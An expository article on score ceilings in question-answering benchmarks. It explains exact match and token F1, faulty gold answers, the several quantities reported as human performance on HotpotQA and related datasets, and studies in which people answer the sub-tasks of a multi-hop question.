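# Ceilings on question-answering benchmark scores: human performance, annotation errors and what a leaderboard gap means

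## How a question-answering benchmark turns answers into a score

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers, which researchers use to compare computer systems. The stored answer to each question counts as correct and is called the gold answer, and all the gold answers together make up the key. A matcher, which can be a simple rule about spelling, a longer program or a language model, compares each of a system's responses with the gold answer. The system's score is the average of the matcher's results over all the questions. Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score.

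When a rule does the matching, nobody has to be paid to read the responses, and two laboratories can mark the same responses years apart and get the same score. But the score measures agreement with the key, and a correct response may not match it.

### HotpotQA

HotpotQA dates from 2018, which is old for this field, but its human scores are well documented, and that matters more than recency for a study of ceilings. Yang, Qi and colleagues (*HotpotQA*, 2018) collected its 112,779 questions from paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In earlier datasets such as SQuAD, a system could answer most questions by finding one sentence that resembled the question. Yang and colleagues wanted multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining facts from more than one passage, so they had workers write each question from two Wikipedia paragraphs.

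They found the pairs through hyperlinks. If the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the second article's subject usually connects the two, and a question writer can require the reader to identify that subject first. To say when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, for instance, a reader must work out that this is Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. The team restricted the linking subjects to a hand-picked set, because countries attract links from articles with little in common and workers had trouble writing sensible questions about pages like the one on the IPv4 protocol. For about a quarter of the questions, instead of using links, they drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and asked for a comparison. Some of these questions take a yes or no answer, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come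 from the same country.

The worker who wrote a question also marked the sentences that support its answer, and that one worker's answer became the gold answer. Workers could earn bonuses for quantity. One arrangement gave bonuses for writing the most examples in each batch of 200, and another based them on the number of examples written per hour.

The example that opens the paper concerns two rock bands. One paragraph describes *Return to Olympus*, the only album by Malfunkshun, which came out after the band's lead singer, Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone", had died in 1990. The other paragraph is about Mother Love Bone, a Seattle band whose frontman, again Andrew Wood, died days before the planned release of its debut album, *Apple*. The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before *Apple* appeared. A reader first has to identify the member,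 and the paragraph on Mother Love Bone gives Andrew Wood. Then the reader has to find the band he sang in earlier, and the paragraph on the album gives Malfunkshun, which is the gold answer. Splitting the question, answering each part and joining the results are its sub-tasks. (A quick reader might guess the answer from the album's paragraph alone, since it mentions both Wood's death and his later band. Writing from two paragraphs encourages multi-hop questions without guaranteeing them.)

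Systems answer these questions in two settings. In the distractor setting, a system receives ten paragraphs in shuffled order: the two the worker used to write the question and eight others found by a keyword search on the question. In the full wiki setting, it receives only the question and must search the first paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles. The full wiki setting is much harder. Yang and colleagues' baseline system matched the gold answer exactly on 45.46% of the test questions in the distractor setting and 25.23% in the full wiki setting.

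Each setting has its own test set of 7,405 questions, because the ten paragraphs supplied with a question would reveal much of what a system is meant to find by searching in the full wiki setting. Researchers use another 7,405 questions, the validation set, to check a system during development, and the remaining 90,564 are for training.

The test and validation questions were selected to be hard, so they are not a random sample of the whole collection. Yang and colleagues first set aside 18,089 questions, mostly ones that a reader can answer from a single paragraph. They then trained a model on part of the rest, tested it on the remainder, and moved every question it answered correctly and with high confidence into the training data. The test and validation questions come from what was left. This did keep the test hard, but a correct answer is also marked wrong when the gold answer is wrong,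 so the filter could in principle have raised the share of bad questions in the test sets.

The test answers are not public, so a team that wants an official score has to submit its system, and everyone else uses the validation set. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, uses only the 458 of the 7,405 validation questions whose answer is yes or no, because those answers are easier to pick out of a longer response. The difficulty of matching responses can thus determine which questions researchers ask.

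### Exact match and token F1

HotpotQA scores answers with two main metrics, both of which SQuAD used before it. A program normalises the response and the gold answer before applying either metric. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) describes, the program converts both texts to lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match (EM) is all or nothing. For a response $r$ and a gold answer $g$,

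$$\mathrm{EM}(r,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{norm}(r)=\mathrm{norm}(g)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let $|r|$ and $|g|$ be the number of words in the normalised response and gold answer, and $c$ the number of words they have in common, counting repeats. Precision is the share of the response's words that also occur in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that also occur in the response, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

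$$P=\frac{c}{|r|},\qquad R=\frac{c}{|g|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2c}{|r|+|g|}.$$

If the two share no words, F1 is 0. Both metrics give a number between 0 and 1 for each question, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually as a percentage.

Suppose the question is "Who was president of the United States in 2010?", the gold answer is "Barack Obama" and a system responds "President Barack Obama". After normalisation, the response has three words and the gold answer has two. The strings differ, so EM is 0. They share two words, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/2 = 1, and F1 is 2 × (2/3) × 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Other responses to the same question score as follows.

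| Response | Right? | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| barack obama. | yes | 1 | 1 |
| President Barack Obama | yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| Obama | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| the 44th president of the United States | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Michelle Obama | no | 0 | 0.5 |

The last two rows show a problem with scoring answers by matching words. A correct description that shares no word with the gold answer earns nothing under either metric, while the name of the wrong person earns half a point under F1. F1 penalizes extra or missing words less than EM does, but it doesn't measure whether the words refer to the right thing.

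Researchers also adapt these metrics as training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* trains a model on HotpotQA questions and gives an exact match a reward of 1. The reward for any other response is its F1 if that is at least 0.3, and zero otherwise, so "Michelle Obama" would still receive 0.5.

HotpotQA also applies EM and F1 to the supporting sentences. For each question, its joint score multiplies the precision on the answer by the precision on the supporting sentences, and does the same for recall. The official HotpotQA leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, so a system can rank above one with a higher answer score. In the distractor setting, the sixth-place system has an answer EM of 70.74, while the seventh-place system has 70.92.

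As of June 2025, the top entry in the distractor setting was Beam Retrieval, from August 2023, with an answer EM of 72.69 and an F1 of 85.04. The top entry in the full wiki setting was AISO, from May 2021, with 67.46 and 80.52. Newer results appear in papers. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplied the evidence along with the question and measured 84.7% to 89.8% for GPT-5.6 and 87.6% to 90.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the prompt and on where the answer appeared in the text. In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small open model that had to search Wikipedia for itself reached an EM of 48.89. Neither paper's results are directly comparable with the leaderboard's, because the material supplied and the matching rules differ.

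### The ceiling

Beam Retrieval's EM is 27.31 points short of 100. Treating that gap as the share of questions the system still gets wrong, or as the room left for improvement, assumes that a system that was always right would score 100%.

The ceiling is the score that such an answerer could actually expect, given the key and the matcher. If a benchmark has $N$ questions with gold answers $g_1,\dots,g_N$, and $m$ is the matcher, then

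$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[m(r_i^{*},g_i)\right],$$

where $r_i^{*}$ is a correct response to question $i$. The expectation is there because a question can have several correct responses, or several ways of wording one, and an answerer who is always right may give any of them. The difference between 100% and the ceiling is the ceiling loss.

An invented benchmark of ten questions illustrates the definition. Eight are sound and have only one natural answer, so our perfect answerer scores 1 on each. The ninth has a wrong gold answer that shares no words with the correct one, so a correct response scores 0. The tenth is the question about the president, to which the perfect answerer responds "Barack Obama" half the time and "President Barack Obama" the other half. Under EM, the tenth question scores 0.5 on average, and the ceiling is 8.5 out of 10, or 85%.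 Under F1, it scores 0.9 on average, and the ceiling is 89%. Because the ceiling depends on the matcher as well as the key, quoting one without naming the metric makes little sense.

A system can score above the ceiling by learning how the key words its answers. For example, a system that learned from the training questions that the key leaves titles off names would respond "Barack Obama" every time and score 90% under EM, above the ceiling of 85%, with no more factual knowledge than the perfect answerer.

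A system's score also depends on the material it receives. One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. The player is Buddy Hield, and the Wikipedia text, from October 2017, puts him at the Sacramento Kings. He left Sacramento in 2022. The gold answer works for a system given the 2017 paragraph, but a system that answers from memory or searches today's web won't match it if it answers correctly.

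The ceiling in question answering usually comes from the answer key and the matcher, but other kinds of benchmark can have ceilings for other reasons. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares people and language models on detective cases whose evidence comes on separate cards. The way the task distributes evidence and awards points puts its nominal top score of 3 out of reach even for a superhuman reasoner, because most of the questions need information from several cards.

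People also score below 100% on benchmarks like HotpotQA, for three reasons. First, some questions are faulty because the gold answer is wrong, the supplied material contains no answer, or more than one answer is defensible. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) reports a HotpotQA question whose two paragraphs support "actor" as well as the gold answer. Second, the matcher can reject a correct answer because of its wording, as with "President Barack Obama". Third, people make mistakes, such as misreading a date or stopping at Mother Love Bone when the correct answer is Malfunkshun.

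Only faulty items and failed matches lower the ceiling, because a perfect answerer would still lose points to them but would make no mistakes. If a group of people scores 90%, the missing ten points could come almost entirely from faulty items and failed matches or almost entirely from the group's own mistakes, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

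## The different numbers reported as human performance

Researchers used people to estimate the limits of language systems long before question-answering leaderboards existed. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (1992), Gale, Church and Yarowsky had two programs for deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a writer meant. After using the programs for a few months, they were convinced that both were remarkably good. They wanted more objective evidence, which required a rough idea of the best and worst scores to expect.

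In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky set a separate upper limit for each annotator. Seven graduate students in computer science, none with formal training in linguistics, each bracketed the simple noun phrases in 500 sentences, such as "the man" in "the man ran", and a program learned the task from each student's work. The students then bracketed another 100 sentences, which Ngai and Yarowsky marked against the Penn Treebank, an annotated collection of newspaper text. The best student got an F-measure (F1, here counted over noun phrases instead of words) of 92.92 and the worst 83.86. Each program did nearly as well as the student it had learned from, so Ngai and Yarowsky treated a student's agreement with the Treebank as an effective upper bound on any system trained on that student's data.

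That claim is much narrower than the idea that people set a limit for machines in general. The same kind of program had scored 92.0 in earlier work after training on the Treebank. Five of the seven students scored lower, although they were tested on different sentences. The students had spent about 15 minutes comparing their brackets with the Treebank's, while the program had learned the Treebank's conventions from a far larger sample. People who take a question-answering benchmark have often had similarly little exposure to its conventions.

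### Five ways to score the same people

Papers on question answering use "human performance" and similar labels for at least five different quantities. To see how much these can differ, suppose a group of people answers yes-or-no questions, the answer key has no mistakes, and each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

| Quantity | How researchers obtain it | Invented group |
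|---|---|---|
| One person's score | Mark each person's answers against the key and average the results | 70% |
| Majority answer's score | Take the most common of three people's answers and mark it against the key | 78.4% |
| Agreement | Mark one person's answers against another person's, without using the key | 58% |
| Best of several | Mark three people's answers against the key and keep the highest mark for each question | 97.3% |
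| Super-annotator | Combine many people's votes into one answer by a rule set in advance, then mark that answer | 97.4% with 21 voters |

Agreement is lowest because two people agree only when both are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%). The last two rows are almost equal, but for the best of three, someone has to use the key to choose which answer to keep, whereas the 21 voters settle on their answer before anyone looks at the key.

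Benchmarks don't use these quantities consistently. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traces where the human scores on several popular leaderboards came from. The score for the first version of SQuAD came from marking one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers, while the second version used a majority vote. Most of the human scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, also come from majority votes, but the score for the task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences is an average over individual people.

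The best systems at the time beat the human EM by 8.3 points on the first SQuAD and by 4.1 points on the second. The first margin is a lead over one arbitrary worker, a baseline that Declerck and colleagues think probably underestimates people, while the second is a lead over a vote, so the larger margin doesn't show that systems were further ahead of people on the first dataset. They also note that people and systems were often tested on different sets of questions. On one SuperGLUE task, the human score comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while systems have to answer all of it.

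### What agreement can and can't limit

There is a large literature on measuring agreement between annotators. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) sorts the measures by type of task and recommends reporting confidence intervals and patterns of disagreement along with the agreement score. In question answering, researchers usually just compute EM or F1 between one person's answers and another's.

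Even without an answer key, how often people agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If a question has only one right answer and two people answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. So if they differ on 20% of the questions, their average accuracy can't be above 90%. It could be far lower, because they may make the same mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses this kind of reasoning to test whether a model is superhuman. It derives an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy from several annotators' labels, and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The model counts as superhuman if its lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound.

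A system's score can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other, although that rate is commonly mistaken for a limit. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argue this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, using a large set of simulations, and the invented group above is an example. Two members of the group agree on 58% of the questions, but a system that was always right would agree with any one member on 70%, because each member is right that often.

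The agreement rate matters when the answer key is a majority vote. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show that if 60% of experts would choose the majority label for an item, another expert of the same kind can expect to match it 60% of the time. They checked this on chest X-rays for which the majority of five radiologists had set the key and three other radiologists had given readings. The other radiologists' accuracy was 95% where the five had all agreed and 63% where they had split three to two.

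The comparison with machines also changed on the divided cases. In identifying support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 when the five had agreed, more than 22 points ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the three-to-two cases their F1 fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' score of about 0.76. This happened because the key had become so uncertain that expertise no longer helped much in matching it, not because the models had improved.

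HotpotQA's answer key holds one worker's answer to each question rather than a majority vote. Elangovan and colleagues warn against treating a single opinion as full agreement, because the true rate of agreement is unknown until someone collects more opinions. HotpotQA's creators collected more answers for a sample of the questions.

### HotpotQA's human score and upper bound

Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from the validation and test sets and had at least three new crowd workers answer each one. They then calculated two figures.

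For the figure it calls human performance, HotpotQA treated the original worker's answer as the response and the new workers' answers as references, and used whichever reference gave the highest F1. This gave an EM of 83.60 and an F1 of 91.40. HotpotQA marks systems the other way round, with the original worker's answer as the gold answer, but swapping the two changes neither score, because EM only tests whether two strings are identical and the formula for token F1, $2c/(|r|+|g|)$, is symmetric. So the new workers would also score 83.60 and 91.40 against the gold answers if somebody picked the best of their answers to each question. In the terms of the table above, HotpotQA's "human" score is a best-of-several score, and a typical worker would have scored less.

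The other figure, the "upper bound", is an EM of 96.80 and an F1 of 98.77. To calculate it, Yang and colleagues scored each worker's answer against all the other workers' answers and kept the highest result for each question. The gold answer has no special standing among these answers, so a question with four answers gets an EM of 1 if any two of them match.

The upper bound can be high even where the answer key is wrong. If the worker who wrote the question about Andrew Wood's former band had recorded "Mother Love Bone" by mistake, and three new workers all answered "Malfunkshun", the question would get full credit in the upper bound because the three agreed. A system that answered "Malfunkshun" would get zero. Yang and colleagues offer the high figures as evidence that workers agree with each other, and the figures do support that, but they don't show that a system could score 96.80.

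Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues made a similar objection in *Natural Questions*. The procedure splits the four answers into one response and three references in whichever way gives the best result, so the references are not typical of the answers that HotpotQA uses to mark systems. They doubted that the bound was achievable.

The two EM figures imply that on 164 of the 1,000 questions, the gold answer matched none of the new workers' answers exactly, but that only 32 questions had no two matching answers at all. So on at least 132 questions, two or more of the new workers agreed on an answer that differed from the gold answer. Some of those gold answers must be wrong, but others will differ only in wording, and sometimes two workers will have made the same mistake. The human F1 is 7.8 points above the human EM, so a fair number of the mismatched answers share words with the gold answer.

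The sample may also not represent the test set well. In the distractor setting, Yang and colleagues' baseline system had an EM of 60.88 on the 1,000 questions and 45.46 on the full test set. With a sample that size, chance would explain a difference of only two or three points. Either these questions were easier than the rest or the baseline was a different version. If the questions were easier, people would probably do worse on the full test set too.

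### The same measurement on three datasets

The label "upper bound" has led to at least one unequal comparison. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They generated its questions by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. Three graduate students answered 100 of the test questions, with an average EM of 80.67 and an average F1 of 82.34. Keeping the best of the three answers to each question raised these scores to 91.00 and 91.79.

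Ho and colleagues described the gap between their upper-bound F1 of 91.79 and HotpotQA's 98.8 as relatively small. But their figure comes from scoring students' answers against the answer key, while HotpotQA's comes from scoring workers' answers against one another. The comparable HotpotQA figure is the one labelled "human", 91.40, which is only 0.39 points below theirs.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, avoided the problem by measuring three datasets in the same way. MuSiQue is their own dataset of multi-hop questions, built by chaining two to four simpler questions. They shuffled together 125 questions from each of MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and collected three answers to every question from crowd workers who had passed a qualifying round. They marked the most common of the three answers against the key to get a human score, breaking ties at random,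 and marked the best of the three to get an upper bound.

Arranged by what the researchers measured, whatever they called it, the F1 scores from all three papers look like this:

| Dataset and study | One person, average | Majority of three | Best of several, against the key | Best match between workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues | | | 91.40 | 98.77 |
| HotpotQA, Trivedi and colleagues | | 84.5 | 91.8 | |
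| 2WikiMultihopQA, Ho and colleagues | 82.34 | | 91.79 | |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Trivedi and colleagues | | 83.2 | 89.0 | |
| MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues | | 78.0 | 88.6 | |

The two HotpotQA studies used different workers and different samples, but their best-of-several F1 scores differ by less than half a point. The studies seem to contradict each other because they label these scores differently. One reports its best-of-several score, 91.40, as human performance and gives an upper bound of 98.77. The other reports its best-of-several score, 91.8, as the upper bound and gives human performance as 84.5.

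What someone concludes about a system depends a good deal on which column they compare it with. Beam Retrieval's F1 of 85.04 on the HotpotQA leaderboard is half a point above the majority answer, more than six points below the best of several, and nearly 14 below the best match between workers.

Trivedi and colleagues also measured agreement on MuSiQue by picking one of the three workers at random and scoring that worker's answer against the other two. The F1 was 84.1, six points higher than the majority answer's F1 against the key. Part of the difference is due to having two references to match instead of one. The rest could be because workers sometimes agreed on an answer that wasn't in the key.

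These samples are small, so the differences between datasets deserve caution. In the majority column, the 1.3-point gap between HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA is fewer than two questions out of 125. The 6.5-point gap between HotpotQA and MuSiQue is about eight questions, so MuSiQue is plausibly harder for people to match, but the gap is not enough to establish it.

Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, objected that earlier human scores often came from only a few participants, such as three graduate students, and recruited 40 crowd workers for a study of 2WikiMultihopQA. They excluded one worker whose answers made no sense, and the other 39 averaged 80.2% when they answered multi-hop questions directly. This is an estimate of one person's score, and it is close to the students' average EM of 80.67. But each worker's score came from only five such questions, so the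 study is much better evidence about variation among people than about a dataset of 192,606 questions.

### Why the best of several keeps rising

If each person matches the gold answer with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ people matches it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each person independently matches the reference answer with probability $p = 0.7$, three people all miss with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so at least one of them matches 97.3% of the time. With two people the figure is 91%, and with five it is 99.8%. A researcher can therefore raise the "upper bound" by collecting more answers, even if no individual gets better at answering questions. Two of these bounds are comparable only if they come from the same number of people.

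No single person could get the 97.3%, because the best-of-three score counts a question as correct if any of three people gave the gold answer. If two say yes and one says no, the score uses whichever answer matches the key. Someone who saw all three answers but not the key would have no way to know which to choose. Guessing can also produce a high score. On yes-or-no questions, three people who each flip a coin have an expected best-of-three score of 87.5%.

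People's misses cluster on particular questions, as the 2WikiMultihopQA figures show. The three students matched the key exactly 80.67% of the time on average. If their misses had been independent and equally likely on every question, all three would have missed about 0.7% of the questions, which is less than one in a sample of 100. All three missed nine. Some of these nine will have had a wrong gold answer or no answer in the paragraphs, and others may just have been too hard for all three students.

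The best-of-several score can be below or above the ceiling. It is too low if every worker fails a hard but sound question, because a perfect answerer would get it right. It is too high if a gold answer is wrong and one of the workers happens to make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Adding workers makes it more likely that someone will solve the hard question, but also that someone will repeat the writer's mistake, so the score rises without becoming a better estimate of the ceiling.

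### The Natural Questions super-annotator

Kwiatkowski and colleagues wanted an upper bound on scores that didn't depend on seeing the answer key. Their benchmark, Natural Questions, was built at Google and pairs each real search query with a Wikipedia page. An annotator selects a long answer, usually a paragraph, and if possible a short answer within it, such as a name. If the page doesn't answer the question, the annotator marks it as having no answer. People often disagree about whether a page contains an answer, so five annotators labeled each question in the development and test sets.

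If at least two of the five annotators selected a long answer, a system has to select one of their answers to be marked correct. If fewer than two did, it has to respond that there is no answer. The same rule applies to short answers. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions with an answer that it answers correctly. F1 combines the two as before, but it counts whole questions instead of words, so the scores aren't comparable with HotpotQA's.

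To find out how well people could do under this rule, Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 25 annotations for each of a small set of questions. They used five as the answer key and treated the other 20 as votes. If fewer than eight of the 20 voters had selected any answer, the super-annotator's response was that the page has no answer. Otherwise, its response was the answer with the most votes. The threshold of eight out of 20 is the same proportion as the two out of five in the marking rule.

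For comparison, they also marked a single annotator against five references.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, single annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Long answers, super-annotator | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Short answers, single annotator | 63.4 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
| Short answers, super-annotator | 79.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

The super-annotator gains 13.8 points on long answers and 18.2 on short ones. Unlike HotpotQA's upper bound, this procedure keeps the references fixed and chooses the response without using them, so a system could follow the same strategy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues call the super-annotator's score an effective upper bound on what a trained model can achieve.

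They also argue that a trained model can beat a single annotator, and a worked case shows why. Suppose that 60% of annotators would select a certain paragraph as the answer to a question, and the other 40% would say that the page has no answer. The chance that at least two of five annotators select the paragraph is

$$1-0.4^5-5\times 0.6\times 0.4^4\approx 0.913.$$

A system that selects the paragraph is therefore right 91.3% of the time. A single annotator selects it only 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, the annotator says there is no answer, and that response is right only 8.7% of the time. The annotator is therefore marked correct about 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.913 + 0.4 × 0.087).

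A model can learn the better strategy because it trains on many annotators' decisions and can use them to estimate how annotators would divide on a new question. Each annotator contributes only one decision. For the simple case where annotators choose between one paragraph and no answer, Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculate that a model should select the paragraph whenever more than about 31% of annotators would. The super-annotator's threshold is 40%, so a model that estimates the split well enough might do slightly better than the super-annotator.

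The advantage in this example comes entirely from predicting what other people will say, not from reading the page better. A careful reader with good reason to think the paragraph doesn't answer the question would score lower than a system that always sides with the 60%. The team's own experts reviewed a sample of the benchmark and found many answers debatable, so this effect could account for a good part of a model's lead over a single annotator.

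*TyDi QA* (2020), the paper behind a benchmark in 11 languages, compares the super-annotator's task to a game with preferred answers, in which the best strategy is to give the answer that most annotators would choose. It contrasts this with a fair contest, like a trivia competition, which tests how likely a correct answer is to be counted as correct. The fair contest is much closer to the ceiling, but it would require a list of every correct answer. Even the large pool of annotators needed for a super-annotator would have cost too much in 11 languages, so the team instead held out one annotator, scored that person against two others, and got an average F1 of 70.1 for short answers. They call this a "lesser estimate" of human performance because an annotator still loses the point for a correct answer that the other two didn't think of.

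## Estimating a ceiling by having people answer the sub-tasks

To separate people's mistakes from faults in the answer key or the matcher, researchers can divide each question into sub-tasks and have people do them one at a time. The procedure for the question about Andrew Wood's former band is as follows.

1. Someone splits the question into "Which member of Mother Love Bone died just before *Apple* appeared?" and "What was that person's former band?"
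2. One person reads the paragraphs, answers the first part without seeing the whole question, and gives "Andrew Wood".
3. Another person gets the second part with that name filled in and answers "Malfunkshun".
4. If a question needs a last operation, such as deciding which of two dates is earlier, a third person or a short program performs it on the earlier answers.
5. The benchmark's own matcher compares the final answer with the gold answer.
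6. A researcher reads every question that lost points and records the reason.

Each person sees only the information needed for their sub-task. Someone who saw the whole question could answer it in their own way, which would make it hard to tell which sub-task a mistake came from.

Each sub-task should be easier than the whole question, so people should make fewer mistakes. Their mistakes are also easier to spot, because the researcher only has to check one short answer against the text. If people do every step well and still score below 100%, the rest of the loss comes from how the question was split, the answer key or the answer matcher, plus any remaining human mistakes. Unlike a wrong key or a strict matcher, a bad split doesn't lower the ceiling, because a perfect answerer can read the whole question. The score people get by answering sub-tasks can therefore be well below the ceiling,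 and the list of reasons for the lost points is more useful than the score.

Having people do the whole chain is a lot of work, so many researchers run smaller studies. Some test people on each step separately and give everyone correct inputs, so that an early mistake can't affect a later step. This measures how hard each step is, but people don't build on their own earlier answers to reach a final one. Other researchers keep a machine system and have people take over one step, usually splitting the question. The change in the system's score shows how many points it was losing at that step.

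### A human chain on HotpotQA

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) built DecompRC, a system that forms sub-questions by copying parts of the original question and passes them to a reading model trained on simpler questions. In *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, they had people replace the reading model on 50 HotpotQA questions to find out how well a reader as good as a person could do with such sub-questions.

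The questions came from the validation set, and the second part of each depends on the answer to the first. Annotators had marked where to divide them. The participants answered the sub-questions without seeing the original question or combining paragraphs, and recorded a failure if they could not answer this way. Their F1 was 72.67.

People do much better on whole questions. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) gave graduate students 200 similar HotpotQA questions in full, with all ten paragraphs, and the students scored 87.37 F1.

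Min, Zhong and colleagues sorted the 15 failures in their chain by cause:

| What went wrong | Questions |
|---|---|
| The gold answer was wrong | 1 |
| The answer matched the gold answer only in part | 3 |
| The person made a mistake | 3 |
| The question was confusing | 1 |
| One part needed more than one paragraph | 2 |
| The parts left out information from the whole question | 2 |
| The first part had several possible answers | 3 |

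They attribute 53% of the failures to wrong gold answers, partial matches and human mistakes, and the other 47% to the split. Those three causes account for only seven of the 15 questions, so the 53% must also include the confusing question.

One of the split failures concerns a question about which animal races each year for a national title as part of a certain kind of college football game. The first part asks which game this is. The paragraphs mention several games of that kind. Only one includes an animal race, but a participant who sees only the first part doesn't know to look for it. The chain loses the point even though the gold answer is right and the participant made no mistake.

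The seven split failures lowered the score on the sample of 50 by at most 14 points. Adding those points back gives 86.67, very close to the graduate students' 87.37. These failures therefore probably explain most of the difference between the scores on the chain and on the whole questions, although agreement this close is partly luck with samples this small.

The study is less informative about errors in the answer key. One wrong gold answer in 50 is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 10%. Annotators marking the splits were also told to skip ambiguous questions, so the sample may contain fewer faulty items than HotpotQA as a whole. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, or whether the same person answered both parts of a question. Someone who did both could have worked out the original question.

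### People in one step of a machine system

Min, Zhong and colleagues also ran their machine reader on 50 questions of the same kind, apparently the same sample, and changed only the source of the splits. F1 was 65.44 with splits from a model trained on 200 examples and 69.44 with splits from one trained on 400. Splits that people marked gave 70.41, and sub-questions that people wrote freely gave 70.76. Human splitting therefore raised F1 by about five points over the 200-example model and one point over the 400-example model.

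The human readers' 72.67 is only 2.26 points above the machine reader's 70.41 with splits of the same type, which is about one question in 50. From the machine's score alone, someone might conclude that a better reader could gain almost 30 points. The human chain suggests that most of those points were out of reach with these splits, this key and this matcher. (The comparison may not be exact. DecompRC has a component that chooses between rival ways of splitting a question. The people worked without it, and the paper doesn't say whether the machine did in this test.)

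Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, also ran models on HotpotQA questions that people had already split, and sorted 50 of the resulting errors by cause. In 40% of them, a wrong answer to an early part led to a wrong final answer, and in 18% the model went wrong at the last step. The other 42% were not real mistakes, mostly because the answer key lacked another form of the correct name. For example, one model answered "Kevin Pollak" where the answer key had "Kevin Elliot Pollak". *Discrete Reasoning Templates for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) similarly examined 52 subtraction questions whose splits people had rewritten, and traced many of its system's apparent mistakes to five questions with wrong labels, one of which had no answer in the passage.

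These percentages are shares of a system's errors, not of all the benchmark's questions. As a system improves, it makes fewer mistakes of its own while the number of wrong gold answers stays the same, so wrong gold answers account for a larger share of the errors.

Splitting a question can also cause mistakes. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a HotpotQA question about the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date when asked directly. When it had to name the artist first, it named Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore and gave Parkinson's birth date. Across the HotpotQA questions in that study, splitting hurt about as often as it helped.

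### Testing each step separately

The October 2025 study by Su and colleagues tested the steps separately. They kept answers from 39 crowd workers, who did five tasks in the same order, using questions from 2WikiMultihopQA.

| Task | What participants worked from | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a whole question | The question and its paragraphs | 80.2% | 97.2 s |
| Split a question into parts | The whole question | 78.2% | 20.2 s |
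| Answer single parts | Ready-made parts and the paragraphs | 84.1% | 138.8 s |
| Combine the answers | The whole question, its parts and their correct answers | 97.3% | 9.2 s |
| Say whether a question is simple or multi-hop | The question | 67.9% | 11.0 s |

Participants were worst at recognising multi-hop questions, even though they had just done four tasks meant to teach them the difference, and guessing would have given 50%. Su and colleagues wanted to find out where people could help an AI system that searches for answers, so this result matters for their study. It matters less for estimating a ceiling, because someone can answer a question correctly without noticing that it has two parts.

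On both whole questions and single parts, people most often went wrong by answering a different question from the one asked, such as giving a name instead of a date. They also confused individuals with similar names. When splitting questions into parts, they most often left out the last step, particularly when it was obvious. For a question about which of two films came out first, someone might write a question about each release date but none comparing the dates. Su and colleagues counted that as an error, but in a real chain the person combining the answers would probably make the comparison anyway. Mistakes in combining answers were rare and had no pattern.

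Language models have shown a roughly similar pattern. *Dr3* (2024) examined 112 off-topic answers that a model-based system gave to a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions. It traced 62% of them to answering the sub-questions, 31% to splitting the original question and only 7% to combining the answers.

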